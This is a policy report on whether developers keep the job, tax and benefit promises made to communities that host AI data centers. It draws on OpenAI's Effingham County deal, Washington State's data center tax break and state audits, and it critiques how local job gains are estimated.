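# Whether Promises Made to Communities That Host AI Infrastructure Are Kept

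## What host communities are promised, and in what form

Developers typically promise communities jobs, tax revenue, money for local services, and limits on noise, water use and electricity costs in return for hosting AI infrastructure. This infrastructure includes data centers, which are buildings full of computer servers, and testing grounds, which are public places where a company tries out an AI system such as self-driving cars, delivery drones or a district full of sensors. The largest data centers now mainly train and run AI models. The host community is the town, county or neighborhood where the facility stands or the trial takes place, including its residents and local government.

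### What a developer needs from the host community

A data center holds servers, storage and network equipment, plus the machinery that keeps them cool. Computers account for about half of its electricity use and cooling for roughly 40%, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a guide for the US Congress. American data centers used about 4.7% of the country's electricity in 2024, and a Department of Energy study projects a share of 9.5% to 15.3% by 2030.

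Cloud and AI companies build hyperscale data centers for their own use, while the owners of colocation centers rent space to other firms. The company that signs with a county is therefore not always the one that will use the building. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the other hyperscale operators control 48% of the world's data center capacity but own and build only about 60% of that themselves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Hyperscale Data Centers to Reach 67% of Global Capacity by 2031* (2026).

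A developer needs permissions from several bodies. Counties control land use through zoning, special use permits, site plan reviews and development agreements, according to the National Association of Counties' *Informational Primer and County Considerations* (2026). County staff can approve a data center without a hearing if the zoning code allows it "by right", but if the code requires a special use permit, a planning commission or council must hold a public hearing first. Electricity usually comes from the local utility, which answers to a state regulator, so the county has little say over it. Water often comes from a utility that the town runs.

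Many states grant data centers a sales tax exemption on servers and other equipment. A local government can add a property tax abatement, which reduces or eliminates the site's property tax for a set number of years. In exchange, the company may make a payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT), an agreed yearly sum that replaces part of the abated tax, or pay into a betterment fund for local projects. *Before Breaking Ground*, the Federation of American Scientists' guide for local governments, gives an example in which an abatement saves the developer $90 a year, so the town needs $900 from the fund over ten years to break even. This calculation assumes that the developer would have come without the abatement. The share of investment that would not have come without the tax break is called the but-for share, and nobody can observe it directly.

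A developer can hold every permit it needs and still lose its social licence, which is the continuing acceptance of a project by the people who live with it. Tyndall, Cowie-Haskell and colleagues (2026) warn in *Key Considerations for Data Center Development*, a study for the Bipartisan Policy Center, that the industry now risks losing this acceptance, with dozens of localities pausing new projects.

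Cities make the same bargain when they host tests of driverless taxis or delivery drones. The company needs streets or airspace, and officials welcome it because they expect jobs, investment or better services. The city gives up less land and power, but more of its residents' safety, quiet and personal data. The company again gets access before residents benefit, if they benefit at all.

### One deal, from the first meeting to the site plan

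Outsiders can rarely trace a deal from the start, but reporters have reconstructed one in Effingham County, Georgia, home to 75,000 people near Savannah, where OpenAI plans a $20 billion campus called Project Camellia. The campus would need 3.2 gigawatts, almost as much as three large nuclear reactors produce. The project is bigger than most, but it followed the sequence that Tyndall and colleagues describe for the industry. The developer studies markets, sites and power supply in private, typically under confidentiality agreements, and the project becomes public once it needs a government approval or a public filing.

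On October 30, 2025, Georgia Power, the state's largest utility, brokered the first meeting between OpenAI and the county's Industrial Development Authority, the public body that negotiates tax breaks, according to The Current GA's *Anatomy of a secret coastal Georgia data center deal* (2026). OpenAI then negotiated separately and at the same time with the utility over electricity, a property company over 1,400 acres in an industrial park, and the authority over taxes. County officials took part only in the tax negotiations. The authority's head had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and other officials who hadn't signed one also kept quiet to avoid scaring the company off.

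The binding promises took shape in these private months. After running many spreadsheets, officials settled on a formula under which OpenAI would pay half the normal property tax on its buildings and equipment for 15 years, at 2026 rates. The project needed no rezoning vote because the county had made data centers a by-right use in late 2024, about a year before OpenAI made contact, according to AJC's *OpenAI in Georgia* (2026), an account in Atlanta's daily newspaper.

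On July 21, 2026, the authority's board unanimously approved a 26-page memorandum with Octans GA LLC, an OpenAI affiliate. Three OpenAI delegates attended the vote, but no members of the public did. The memorandum requires Octans to invest $4 billion and create 80 jobs in each of five phases between 2028 and 2034.

The announcement a day later added more promises. In the Effingham County Industrial Development Authority's *Effingham County Leaders Announce Landmark OpenAI Data Center Investment* (2026), officials cited 400 long-term jobs and estimates that the average homeowner's property tax would fall by 40%. In *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026), OpenAI promised that the project would not raise residents' electricity rates, that water use would be minimal, that the community would receive $80 million in benefits over the project's life, and that an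 independent firm would publish a yearly audit. The $80 million is not in the memorandum. A person familiar with the talks told The Current GA that OpenAI had raised the figure from $20 million in the last days before the vote.

In Effingham, the vote came before the project was announced. The same happened in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, according to Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers*. The city council there voted 12 to 0 in July 2024 to approve an agreement with a shell company, seven months before anyone announced a "potential data center project". Meta confirmed its role only in December 2025. Residents hear about a project before the vote when the developer still needs an approval that requires a public hearing. In DeForest, Wisconsin, the village would have to annex 1,600 acres for a proposed data center, and residents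 learned of the plan in October 2025, more than three months before the hearing.

Much was still undecided in Effingham after the signing. The Current GA reported in *As Effingham County data center plan advances, next step is state evaluation* (2026) that the form the county first filed for the state's review of large projects left the water and energy figures blank. A later filing gave a projection of 30,000 gallons of water a day. On November 17 the county commission approved a preliminary site plan, the second of three reviews, according to Van Brimmer's *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast* (2026). Commissioners had pressed for more than the design rules require, and OpenAI extended a 20-foot-high earth bank and a belt of vegetation to dampen noise. Opponents have filed three lawsuits. Construction is expected to begin in early 2027.

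Most promises come due at stages that Effingham has not reached. Construction brings temporary jobs, but the permanent jobs of running the facility begin only when it opens. Payments often depend on milestones, such as the close of construction financing or the start of operations. In Marysville, Ohio, the job estimate is for December 2036. Local bargaining power, however, is greatest before officials grant approvals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development*.

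### Four forms of promise

How enforceable a promise is depends on the form it takes. Nearly all promises to host communities take one of four forms, listed here from legally strongest to weakest. The examples are set in an invented town, Alder Falls.

A statutory condition is a requirement in law that a company must meet to get or keep a tax break. Kansas, for instance, reserves its 20-year sales tax exemption for data centers with more than $250 million in capital costs. Many of these conditions are job thresholds, which set the minimum number of jobs a company must create.

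> State law exempts a data center from sales tax if it employs 40 people within three years. The Alder Falls center employs 30, so the state withdraws the exemption.

This power belongs to the state, though, and the town usually does not share it. The law also does not force the company to hire, since it can give up the exemption rather than pay ten more salaries.

A contract term is something a developer owes under a signed agreement. When the agreement gives the community stated benefits, it is a community benefits agreement (CBA), which Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* defines as a legally binding contract between a developer and a local government or community groups. Most of these agreements go by another name. Of ten data center agreements that the Federation of American Scientists compared, only the one in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, was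 called a CBA; others were development agreements or memoranda.

> The company signs an agreement to pay Alder Falls $500,000 every January for ten years. If it misses a payment, the town can sue.

Some contracts include a clawback, a clause that lets the government take back or reduce a benefit if the company doesn't meet its commitments. Marysville, for example, can recover up to three years of taxes if the data center stops operating for more than a year. Conditions in building or land use permits bind developers in much the same way, so they belong in the same category as these contracts.

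Some signed promises bind the developer only loosely. In St. Louis the developer must make "reasonable efforts" to get half its energy from renewable sources, and if it fails it must only "endeavor" to buy credits instead. The Federation concludes that none of its ten agreements contains a binding employment requirement, yet its own entries describe three that attach financial consequences to missed job targets. El Paso, Texas, cuts the developer's tax grants if the site has fewer than 50 full-time employees. In Warrenton, Missouri, the developer makes extra payments if it creates fewer than 70 jobs, and in St. Louis it owes damages if it hires fewer people than agreed. Perhaps the Federation means that such clauses penalize a shortfall without requiring the developer to hire.

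A projection is a forecast of jobs or revenue that a deal includes but does not require anyone to meet. Marysville's agreement lists 50 permanent jobs and a $4 million payroll as good-faith estimates.

An annex to the Alder Falls agreement estimates $30 million in property tax over ten years. The town receives $19 million, and the company has paid every bill in full.

A pledge is a public commitment by a company that no contract with the community makes binding.

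> At an open house, a company's vice president says the company will build a playground. Two years later the company drops the plan, and residents have no agreement they can enforce in court.

Neither a projection nor a pledge is legally binding. A projection ranks higher because it appears in the deal's own papers, where officials can find it and compare it with the outcome. It is not necessarily more reliable, though, because a company can deliver a pledged playground itself, while a tax total depends on many things outside its control. In a guide for its towns, Cuyahoga County, Ohio, advises them to have an independent reviewer check a developer's economic forecasts and not to settle for spoken promises about noise, emissions, or the use of water and energy, according to Axios' *Cuyahoga County's new data center playbook* (2026).

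Officials and companies tend to run the forms together when they announce a project. Mississippi's governor announced a sales and use tax exemption for a data center of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, along with hundreds of permanent jobs, as Government Technology's *Data Center Projects and the Benefits They Promise the Public* reported. A resident would have to read the statute to learn whether the exemption depends on the jobs. Sorting the Effingham promises takes the same sort of work:

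| Promise in Effingham County | Where it stands | Form |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion invested and 80 jobs in each of five phases | Memorandum | Contract term |
| Half the normal property tax, at 2026 rates, for 15 years | Memorandum | Contract term |
| About $870 million in tax over those 15 years | Development authority's estimate | Projection |
| 40% less property tax for the average homeowner | County manager's statement | Projection |
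| $80 million in community benefits | OpenAI's announcement | Pledge |
| A yearly independent audit | OpenAI's announcement | Pledge |

A company can publicly project more jobs than it is legally bound to provide. OpenAI's affiliate is bound to provide 400 jobs, and contractors' staff count toward that total. A senior OpenAI official told AJC that the company plans for 1,000 or more, but a court could enforce only the 400.

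The audit differs from the other promises because it is a pledge to check on them. OpenAI says it will write its commitments into a "Georgia Community Compact", which could turn some of them into contract terms, depending on who signs it and how. The company has its own reasons to do this. According to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026), it presents Effingham as a model of early engagement while it seeks approval for data centers elsewhere.

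### How a projection fails without a breach

The $870 million figure for Effingham County is a forecast, and short of fraud, nobody breaks the law when a forecast proves wrong. The total averages $58 million a year, compared with the $7 million paid in 2025 by Georgia Power, until now the county's largest taxpayer. But the contract obliges OpenAI's affiliate only to pay what a formula produces. That amount depends on how quickly the company builds and on the appraised value of its buildings and servers each year, and the company may hire its own appraiser, subject to the county's approval. If the servers lose value faster than the authority assumed, the county will receive less without any breach of contract.

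The people who forecast tax revenue seldom have a reason to guess low. Developers commission expert assessments of the expected revenue, and many economic development projects overestimate it to win local support, according to Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026). In Effingham, the officials who wanted the deal worked out the numbers themselves. "We plugged estimates here and there," a person close to the talks recalled. A town can make a forecast binding by writing it into the contract, as in St. Louis, where the developer owes damages if tax revenue falls below the projected annual level.

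### Six verdicts

The form of a promise determines who can enforce it. This report classifies the outcome of each promise separately, using six verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies | In Alder Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The company delivers the full amount on time | It pays $500,000 every January for ten years |
| Kept in part | It delivers some of the amount, or delivers late | It pays in eight of the ten years |
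| Rewritten | The parties change the terms after the deal, and the company meets the new ones | The council agrees to $300,000 a year, and the company pays that |
| Broken | The date passes with little or nothing delivered and no agreed change | It never builds the playground |
| Not yet due | The date lies ahead | The center has not opened, so no one can count its staff |
| Impossible to check | The promise has fallen due, but no public record or clear measure exists | It said it would "minimize" noise, and no one measured any |

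A verdict describes whether a promise was delivered, not whether anyone broke the law. The Alder Falls tax projection is rated "kept in part", at $19 million out of $30 million, although nobody breached anything. The job threshold is also "kept in part", at 30 jobs out of 40, although the state applied its statute exactly. "Rewritten" is a separate verdict because a company can honor every clause in force and still deliver less than residents heard about when their council voted.

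None of the Effingham promises in the table above is due yet. Many others may prove impossible to check, sometimes because of their wording. The Lancaster developers, for example, owe "good faith efforts" to hire locally, and a count of workers cannot show whether they made those efforts. Other promises are clearly worded, but the data needed to check them are missing. Water utility staff and environmental advocates told the Federation of American Scientists that they have no standardized reports from individual data centers, so they cannot compare a center's water use with the amount its developer promised when applying for permits.

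## Permanent jobs: the numbers promised and the numbers counted

Outsiders can seldom check whether a job promise was kept, even though it is usually a plain number and should be the easiest kind of promise to check. Several states that give data centers tax breaks either do not count the jobs at each site or keep the counts confidential. The remaining evidence is a handful of audits, a few figures that companies chose to release, and many estimates.

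Justice and Shepherd (2025) note in *Tax Expenditure Evaluation*, a University of Georgia study of Minnesota's data center exemption, that a data center of tens of thousands of square feet almost always needs fewer than 100 workers, and usually fewer than 50.

### How a threshold shrinks

Washington State's job requirement for data centers grew out of an argument for a tax break. In December 2007 the state's attorney general decided that data centers did not qualify for a tax break meant for manufacturers, and Microsoft and Yahoo stopped building theirs in rural Grant County. The head of the state's Department of Revenue then told legislators that a new break would bring "high-level information technology services and research and development jobs", according to a joint investigation by The Seattle Times and ProPublica. In 2009 Microsoft announced that it was moving its cloud servers out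 of the state, citing local tax laws. In 2010 the legislature passed a sales tax exemption that required each data center to create at least 35 permanent jobs paying 150% of the area's average personal income.

That rule lasted a month. Legislators then approved a second bill, without a public hearing, that let each center choose the lesser of two targets: 35 jobs, or three jobs for every 20,000 square feet of server space. Thirty-five jobs, previously the minimum, became the most a center could owe. The smallest eligible center, with 20,000 square feet of server space, owed three jobs, and one with 100,000 square feet owed 15. Only a center with more than about 233,000 square feet owed the full 35. Some Grant County data centers measure around 500,000 square feet, and even if servers filled all of that space, the company would owe 35 jobs rather than 75.

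The second bill also let companies count security and maintenance contractors toward the total. A building's owner and its tenants could each claim the exemption as long as the building as a whole met the target, even if only one of them had hired anybody.

The penalty stayed strict on paper: a company that misses its target after six years must repay all the tax it saved, according to a summary by the Washington State Legislature. But in 2015 legislators turned down a bill to raise the job requirement and decided to continue the tax break if data centers added value to rural property tax rolls, which any new building does. "You build an outhouse, that's got some value," Matt Gardner of the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy told the reporters. In 2022 the legislature opened the break to the Seattle area and cut the wage requirement for new projects from 150% to 125% of average income.

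About a third of states lowered the eligibility requirements of their data center incentives between 2012 and 2016, according to research by the consultancy Mangum Economics that Justice and Shepherd cite. Michigan now requires 30 jobs paying 150% of the regional median wage. Minnesota and Wisconsin require a minimum investment but no minimum number of jobs, although Minnesota's stated aim is to create jobs.

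Some tax specialists think job thresholds were a mistake from the start. In every state but Nevada, ordinary manufacturers get their machinery free of sales tax without pledging any jobs, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026). These specialists argue that business equipment should not be subject to sales tax at all, and that the exemption was never a payment for jobs. This is a serious argument about tax design, but it doesn't settle whether the promise was kept, because Washington's legislators presented the exemption as a way to get jobs and wrote a repayment clause to enforce the promise. The group also observes that hyperscale data centers often meet the thresholds easily. If so, a company can keep its promise and the host community may still gain very little.

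### 108,320 jobs, or 417

Washington State's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Committee (JLARC) has checked the rural job rule once, in *Data Center Equipment* (2017). Its staff calculated that the companies then holding exemption certificates were required to provide 260 jobs in total. Annual reports from 13 recipients showed between 70 and 127 qualifying jobs against a combined target of about 111, so those recipients may have beaten the target or missed it by more than a third. The auditors said it was too early to tell because the first six-year deadlines had only just begun to arrive. The Department of Revenue also treats the date on each certificate as confidential, so outsiders cannot work out when a company's deadline falls.

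The department did publish a jobs figure every year, but it was useless for counting data center jobs. For 2022 it attributed 108,320 jobs to the 22 companies that received the tax break. That total included each company's entire workforce in Washington, including all 70,379 Microsoft employees in the state. Microsoft told reporters that it employed 417 people in its Washington data centers as of July 2024.

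The same method could also undercount jobs. A T-Mobile subsidiary had saved $5.8 million since 2017 while reporting no employees in the state. T-Mobile said that the disclosure covered one legal entity and that other employees and contractors worked in its data center, but it didn't say how many. The department told the reporters that it had reviewed hiring by 26 recipients. It would not name them or say whether any had fallen short, and it refused the same information to Karen Keiser, a senior member of the state senate's budget committee. Legislators rewrote the 35-job promise before any company had to meet it, and it is impossible to check whether the companies kept the weaker version.

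A technology industry group estimated in 2022 that data centers had created 760 full-time jobs in Washington over four years. The Washington Department of Revenue's *Data Center Workgroup's Adopted Findings* (2025) puts the direct jobs in the town of Quincy alone at about 900 but cites no source for the figure. Quincy has about 8,500 people, so 900 jobs would be a lot for the town, though some of the workers may live elsewhere.

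Washington's urban tax break has a clearer record. Companies using it reported 53 new jobs that met the wage test and saved an estimated $42.4 million between 2023 and 2026, according to JLARC's *2026 tax preference review* (2026). They used it only to refurbish existing buildings, not to build new data centers. The legislative auditor recommended letting it expire. According to Focal News' *Washington Data Center Tax Break Delivered 53 Jobs for $42 Million* (2026), a JLARC analyst said at a hearing on December 2, 2026 that the savings were out of proportion to the jobs and that the companies would probably have invested anyway. Representative Gerry Pollet, the committee's chair, added that the Department of Revenue had not yet verified the job figures that employers had reported.

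By then the legislature had begun to withdraw the benefit. Since July 1, 2026, operators can no longer use the exemption to replace or refurbish old servers (Plautz, 2026, *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives*). Governor Bob Ferguson has proposed ending the remaining exemptions, on equipment for new data centers and the labor to install it (Robinson, 2026, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*). Unless the legislature agrees, the rural exemption runs until 2048. In 2024, state officials said its next audit might not take place until 2034.

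### Four other states

In Nevada, companies pledged only about 300 permanent jobs in return for $457 million in projected tax breaks, according to The Nevada Independent's *Have data center tax breaks helped Nevada's economy?* Each company must employ either 10 or 50 people, depending on the terms it qualifies under. By January 2025, the state had completed audits of three of the 13 data centers with active deals and had published a job total for only one company. ProPublica had listed Nevada among the states that publish job numbers for each site, so the state evidently has a reporting system, though one with very little data. A 2023 analysis found 4,550 people working in Nevada data centers, but that total includes centers that never received a tax break, so it cannot show whether companies created the 300 promised jobs.

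In Oregon, companies that apply for a property tax break commit to a set number of jobs, and local governments decide whether to grant the break. Auditors from the Secretary of State's office found that Business Oregon, the state's development agency, did not really track how many jobs each project created, according to the trade publication Data Center Knowledge. County tax assessors sent in incomplete job and wage figures. The problem extended well beyond data centers. For 11 of 15 incentive programs, the auditors found it "difficult or impossible" to determine from public information whether a business had met the requirements.

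Consultants paid by Facebook linked its data center in Prineville, Oregon, to 207 jobs in the surrounding region in 2013. That figure includes any job the center's spending might support, so it is not a count of people who worked there.

Minnesota's statewide figure is also an estimate, based on each building's size, type and power rating rather than on payrolls. Justice and Shepherd estimate that the centers using the exemption had 677 permanent jobs in 2024, or about 16 for each of the 42 centers that had qualified.

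Illinois publishes the number of jobs at each data center every year, according to ProPublica, and its tax exemption has continued to attract companies, which saved more than $653 million in 2023. Virginia law forbids the state to publish data center figures that could identify a business, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). The lack of site figures outside Illinois is therefore at least partly a choice by legislators. Washington's lawmakers, for example, twice rejected proposals to publish them.

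### How ordinary subsidies compare

Data centers are not the only projects that fall short on jobs. Virginia has tracked what companies of all kinds did after they accepted state grants. Its auditor is the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, which shares the initials JLARC with Washington's committee. In JLARC's *Economic Development Incentives 2025* (2025), it reviewed grants from fiscal years 2015 to 2024 and compared the results of completed projects with the goals in their award agreements:

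| Goal | Share of completed projects that met it |
|---|---|
| Investment | 63% |
| Average wage | 41% |
| Number of jobs | 28% |

The count rightly includes projects that collapsed. The result was not a one-off, since JLARC's *Economic Development Incentives 2022* (2022) found that only a quarter of projects had met their job goals.

Projects that miss their job targets can still create jobs. In one large Virginia fund, 23% of projects hit their targets, but all the projects together created 52% of the jobs expected. The state recovered about $75 million from 137 projects that fell short, and it canceled or reduced other awards before paying them.

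These percentages don't necessarily apply to data centers. Companies seeking large grants have a reason to promise many jobs, and they often fall short. States set a low job minimum for data centers seeking tax exemptions, so data centers might well meet it more often than 28% of the time. The grants do show that companies deliver buildings more reliably than jobs, even when they have signed agreements to deliver both.

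### Promise and headcount, project by project

Very few public records give both the number of jobs promised and the number counted at one site. Virginia's grant files allow this comparison for some projects, because dividing an award by its cost per expected job gives the number of jobs the company promised. The table lists these projects with the data center cases.

| Project | Jobs promised or required | Jobs counted | Verdict |
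|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services, Virginia grant | 1,500 | 1,682 | Kept |
| Micron, semiconductors, Virginia grant | About 1,106 | 415 | Kept in part |
| Volvo, trucks, Virginia grant | About 777 | 65 | Broken |
| 13 recipients of Washington's rural tax break | About 111 | 70 to 127 | Impossible to check |
| Microsoft's data centers in Washington | Not public | 417 | Impossible to check |
| 13 data centers in Nevada | About 300 | Published for one company | Impossible to check for most |

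Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, beat its hiring target by 12%. But it invested only $113 million, or about $67,000 per job, while OpenAI's Effingham memorandum works out at $50 million per job. Amazon's jobs were therefore almost certainly in offices rather than data centers. When a cloud company cites its hiring record, a town should ask what kind of building those employees work in.

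The number of jobs at a data center depends on which workers are counted. Centeris, a colocation center in Puyallup, Washington, has 21 full-time data center employees. The workgroup's findings also list 45 union workers who keep the center running, 50 to 100 workers from outside firms who maintain its equipment, and five to ten staff for each tenant. Some of these groups may overlap, but the total could be 21 or well over 100, depending on which are included. Leaving out contractors would understate the jobs a center brings. Including them can mislead, though, if residents assume the total officials announce means staff, or if a contractor who visits several centers is counted at each one.

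### What each job cost

Dividing the tax break by the number of jobs gives the subsidy per job. This crude measure lets officials compare deals, but only if both figures cover the same length of time, which they often don't.

Microsoft saved nearly $68.4 million in Washington in 2023, or about $164,000 for each of its 417 data center workers. Nevada gave the carmaker Tesla a $1.25 billion deal for 6,500 promised jobs, or roughly $190,000 each. The Tesla figure covers the whole deal, while the Microsoft figure covers only one year. Between 2018 and 2023, Microsoft saved more than $300 million, or over $700,000 for each of the same 417 jobs, and its savings continued after that.

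| Tax break | Period | Jobs in the calculation | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon data centers | One year (2015) | Not stated | $87,000 to $500,000 |
| Minnesota exemption | One year (2024) | 677, estimated | $101,000 |
| Microsoft in Washington | One year (2023) | 417, company figure | $164,000 |
| Washington rural exemption | One year (average) | 260, required | $205,000 |
| Microsoft in Washington | Six years | 417, company figure | Over $700,000 |
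| Washington urban exemption | 2023 to 2026 | 53, reported by companies | $800,000 |
| Nevada data centers | Whole deals | About 300, promised | $1.5 million |
| Minnesota exemption | 2013 to 2024 | 677, estimated | $1.5 million |

Minnesota appears twice with the same 677 jobs, but the cost per job is about fifteen times as high over the longer period. Officials also confuse costs over different periods. After the December hearing in Washington, Focal News reported Representative Pollet's figure of roughly $275,000 per job as the cost over four years. That figure is one year's lost revenue, $14.6 million, divided by 53 jobs. The cost since 2023 is about $800,000 per job.

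Data center jobs are very expensive compared with the total incentives per job in other industries' deals. Virginia's grants averaged $8,194 per expected job, and the highest was $63,291. A sales tax exemption costs much more per job because it grows with the value of the servers, which make up most of the investment and need replacing every few years, while the number of workers hardly changes.

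These figures understate the cost per job in one respect, because they treat every job as a result of the tax break. Justice and Shepherd estimate a but-for share of 24% to 50% in Minnesota, which would mean that each job the exemption caused cost the state two to four times the figure in the table. The correction for Virginia's grants is at least as large, since JLARC cites research that 75% to 98% of subsidized projects would have gone ahead anyway. The figures also overstate the cost in another respect, because they don't subtract the taxes that data centers pay.

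Supporters of the exemptions prefer to count jobs across the whole economy, which sharply lowers the cost per job. Virginia's JLARC reported in November 2026 that each $1 million in exempted sales tax generated 29 jobs, according to *Data center sales tax break cost state $4 billion over 5 years* (Scott, 2026). That is about $34,000 per job, but the figure reflects jobs across the state's economy, not the staff of the centers. Such totals depend heavily on how many other jobs each data center job is assumed to support. Presenters told Washington's workgroup that each supports four to six, while Justice and Shepherd's model for Minnesota gives about one.

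### Construction jobs

Building a data center takes far more people than running one, and announcements often list construction and permanent jobs side by side. Washington's urban review gives figures of 300 builders and 53 permanent staff. Adding them would produce a total of 353 jobs, most of which would end when construction does.

Hours of work allow a fairer comparison. The conversion of the Centeris building took 21 months. Its 130 union electricians worked about 275,000 hours, or roughly one full-time year each, and members of other trades worked another 121,000. The total is about 190 years of full-time work, which would take the center's 21 employees about nine years. Construction is a large part of the work a data center brings, and a count of permanent staff leaves it out.

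Construction jobs last only as long as companies keep building. In Minnesota, construction jobs at the qualifying centers peaked at an estimated 2,292 in 2013. No new center qualified after 2020, and by 2022 the construction work had stopped. Construction has lasted longer in northern Nevada, where one complex can have up to a dozen buildings and each can take two years. The local electricians' union has 4,000 members and visiting workers in the field there, and its business manager, Jacob Haas, told The Nevada Independent that about 80% of them are on data center projects. That is about 3,200 electricians, more than ten times the number of permanent jobs that companies promised in return for their tax breaks. Washington's unions also cited jobs in arguing for that state's exemption, noting that the industry was supporting 350 to 400 apprentices in the center and northeast of the state in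 2024.

Many of these workers come from elsewhere. Haas's electricians had come from all over the country, and Michael Hicks, an economist at Ball State University who studies data center tax breaks, asks why a state should pay for construction jobs that go to people who don't live there. Nevada's agreements require that Nevadans make up at least half of the construction workforce at each center with a tax break. State auditors check the share, but the state will not release their reports, so the public cannot tell whether any company has met the requirement.

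## What data centers change in local employment and incomes

Developers also promise jobs beyond the site, at the data center's suppliers and at the shops where its workers spend their pay. Nobody can check this promise for a single project, because payroll records don't identify which of those jobs depend on the data center. Economists instead either estimate the jobs in advance from a company's planned spending or later compare counties that got a data center with counties that did not. Advance estimates run to thousands of jobs per site. The comparisons range from no added jobs to a few thousand in a county, and the one with the most convincing design now puts the gain at 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county.

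### How a model turns spending into jobs

Advance estimates usually come from an input–output model, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed. It starts from a table of how much each industry buys from every other. Suppose firms spend 30 cents on supplies for every dollar they sell. A new dollar of sales brings their suppliers 30 cents of orders, the suppliers' own suppliers 9 cents, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about $1.43. A real model does this sum for dozens of industries. The 0.3 becomes a matrix, A, and the total becomes (I − A)⁻¹ multiplied by the new spending, where I is the identity matrix. The modeler then multiplies each industry's extra output by the number of jobs it has per million dollars of output.

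Direct jobs are those in the industry that receives the money, and indirect jobs are those at its suppliers. Induced jobs come from the wages that all these workers spend. To estimate them, modelers treat households as one more industry, which sells labor and pays for groceries, rent and haircuts. A multiplier is the total effect divided by the initial change, such as total jobs per million dollars spent or per direct job.

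Hicks points out in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that this calculation in effect assumes every data center opening is a new job for the region. If an electrician quits a hospital project to wire a data center, the model adds one job and subtracts none. The result is a gross count, but residents who hear it at a public meeting will reasonably take it as a net increase. The method also takes the investment as given, so it ignores the but-for share. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026) note in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers in the United States* that methods that allow for displaced jobs typically produce smaller net effects. Counting every opening as a new job distorts the estimate less where many people are out of work, since the job is then more likely to go to someone who had none.

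### The Brazilian estimate

FGV Projetos' *Brasil como Hub de Infraestrutura Digital* (2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt AI data center would create about 12,560 direct and indirect jobs, of which about 1,860 would be permanent. FGV Projetos is the consulting arm of the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a Brazilian university and research institute. Santos Filho (2026) reports in *Data Centers* that Scala Data Centers and Norgás commissioned the study. Scala describes it as a partnership on its web page *Potential Socioeconomic Impacts Study*, and a Scala senior vice president signed the opening chapter.

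The calculation has four steps:

1. The whole project costs about 25 billion reais, or $5 billion. FGV leaves out the 20 billion for servers, because Brazil would import most of them.
2. Of the remaining 5 billion, for the building and its power and cooling systems, about 1.4 billion goes on imported equipment. That leaves 3.6 billion spent in Brazil.
3. To allow for shortages of workers and suppliers, FGV raises 3.6 to the power of 0.4, which gives 1.7 billion.
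4. It multiplies the 1.7 billion by 7.5 jobs per million reais.

The first two steps are careful, since applying the multiplier to the full 25 billion would have produced 187,500 jobs. The third step cuts the total by more than half, which makes it look cautious too, but the size of the cut depends on the unit of money. FGV worked in billions of reais and got 12,560 jobs. In millions, the same formula reduces 3,624 million to about 27 million, and the estimate falls to 200 jobs.

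The fourth step has a different problem, which is that Brazil's statistics have no separate data center industry, so FGV used the multipliers for software and information services. As a result, 7,731 of the 12,560 jobs fall in that industry and only 150 in building construction, although people in the business told FGV that an average of about 4,173 people work on such a construction site. FGV counts those builders among the software industry's direct jobs. The total therefore reflects how many people software firms employ for each real they earn, which has little to do with how many people it takes to build a data center.

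FGV's estimate of 1,860 permanent jobs assumes that 15% of the total will last. FGV chose that share from the range in earlier research and from conversations with the industry, and it asks readers to treat the numbers as orders of magnitude. About 770 of the permanent jobs are directly linked to the data center: 470 in operations and at headquarters, 50 in maintenance, and 250 in services such as security and cleaning. The other 1,090 could be anywhere in Brazil. Even 770 is a lot for 100 megawatts. OpenAI's affiliate must create 400 jobs in Effingham County for 3,200 megawatts, or 12.5 per 100 megawatts.

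Induced jobs would add another 24,600, for a total of 37,200. FGV Projetos treats the total without induced jobs as a lower bound and the total with them as an upper bound, and says the truth probably lies in between. But if data centers draw workers from other employers, a risk the study mentions, the net gain can fall below the lower bound.

### Choosing which counties to compare

Studies of data centers that have already been built face a different problem, because developers pick places that are already doing well. Bahar and Wright (2026) found in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* that private employment grew by 13.6% between 2003 and 2007 in counties that later got their first large data center, compared with 7.8% elsewhere. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore count growth that was coming anyway as an effect of the data center. The four main studies differ mainly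 in how they deal with this problem.

The economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright found that their estimate of data centers' effect on local employment shrank each time they used a stricter comparison. Their May 2026 paper covered 93 counties that got their first data center of more than 100,000 square feet between 2008 and 2024. A standard regression against other counties showed a 15% rise in private employment. They then compared each host county with a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of other counties whose past employment had followed the same path. This method put the rise at 4.2% after six years, or about 4,400 jobs in the median county.

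A blended comparison group can match a county's past but not what developers know about its future, such as a planned power line or a coming highway. In a magazine excerpt from the research, Bahar and Wright conceded that part of the growth they measured in the information sector, which includes data centers, might reflect the kind of place that attracts cloud companies. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, the current version of the research, therefore compares places where companies built data centers with the sites of 52 projects that companies announced and then canceled. Developers had chosen those sites too, presumably for much the same land, power and fiber. The current version also covers about 1,500 facilities, roughly twice as many as before.

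In places that got a data center, employment over the first decade rose by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications. These industries are small in most counties, so that growth amounts to only 100 to 200 jobs. The old figure of 4,400 counted every private job, while the new one appears to rest on growth in particular industries, so the two are not directly comparable. The earlier paper's nearest equivalent was about 500 jobs in the information sector. Even so, the drop is large. If 4,400 jobs were 4.2% of private employment, 100 to 200 would be less than 0.2%.

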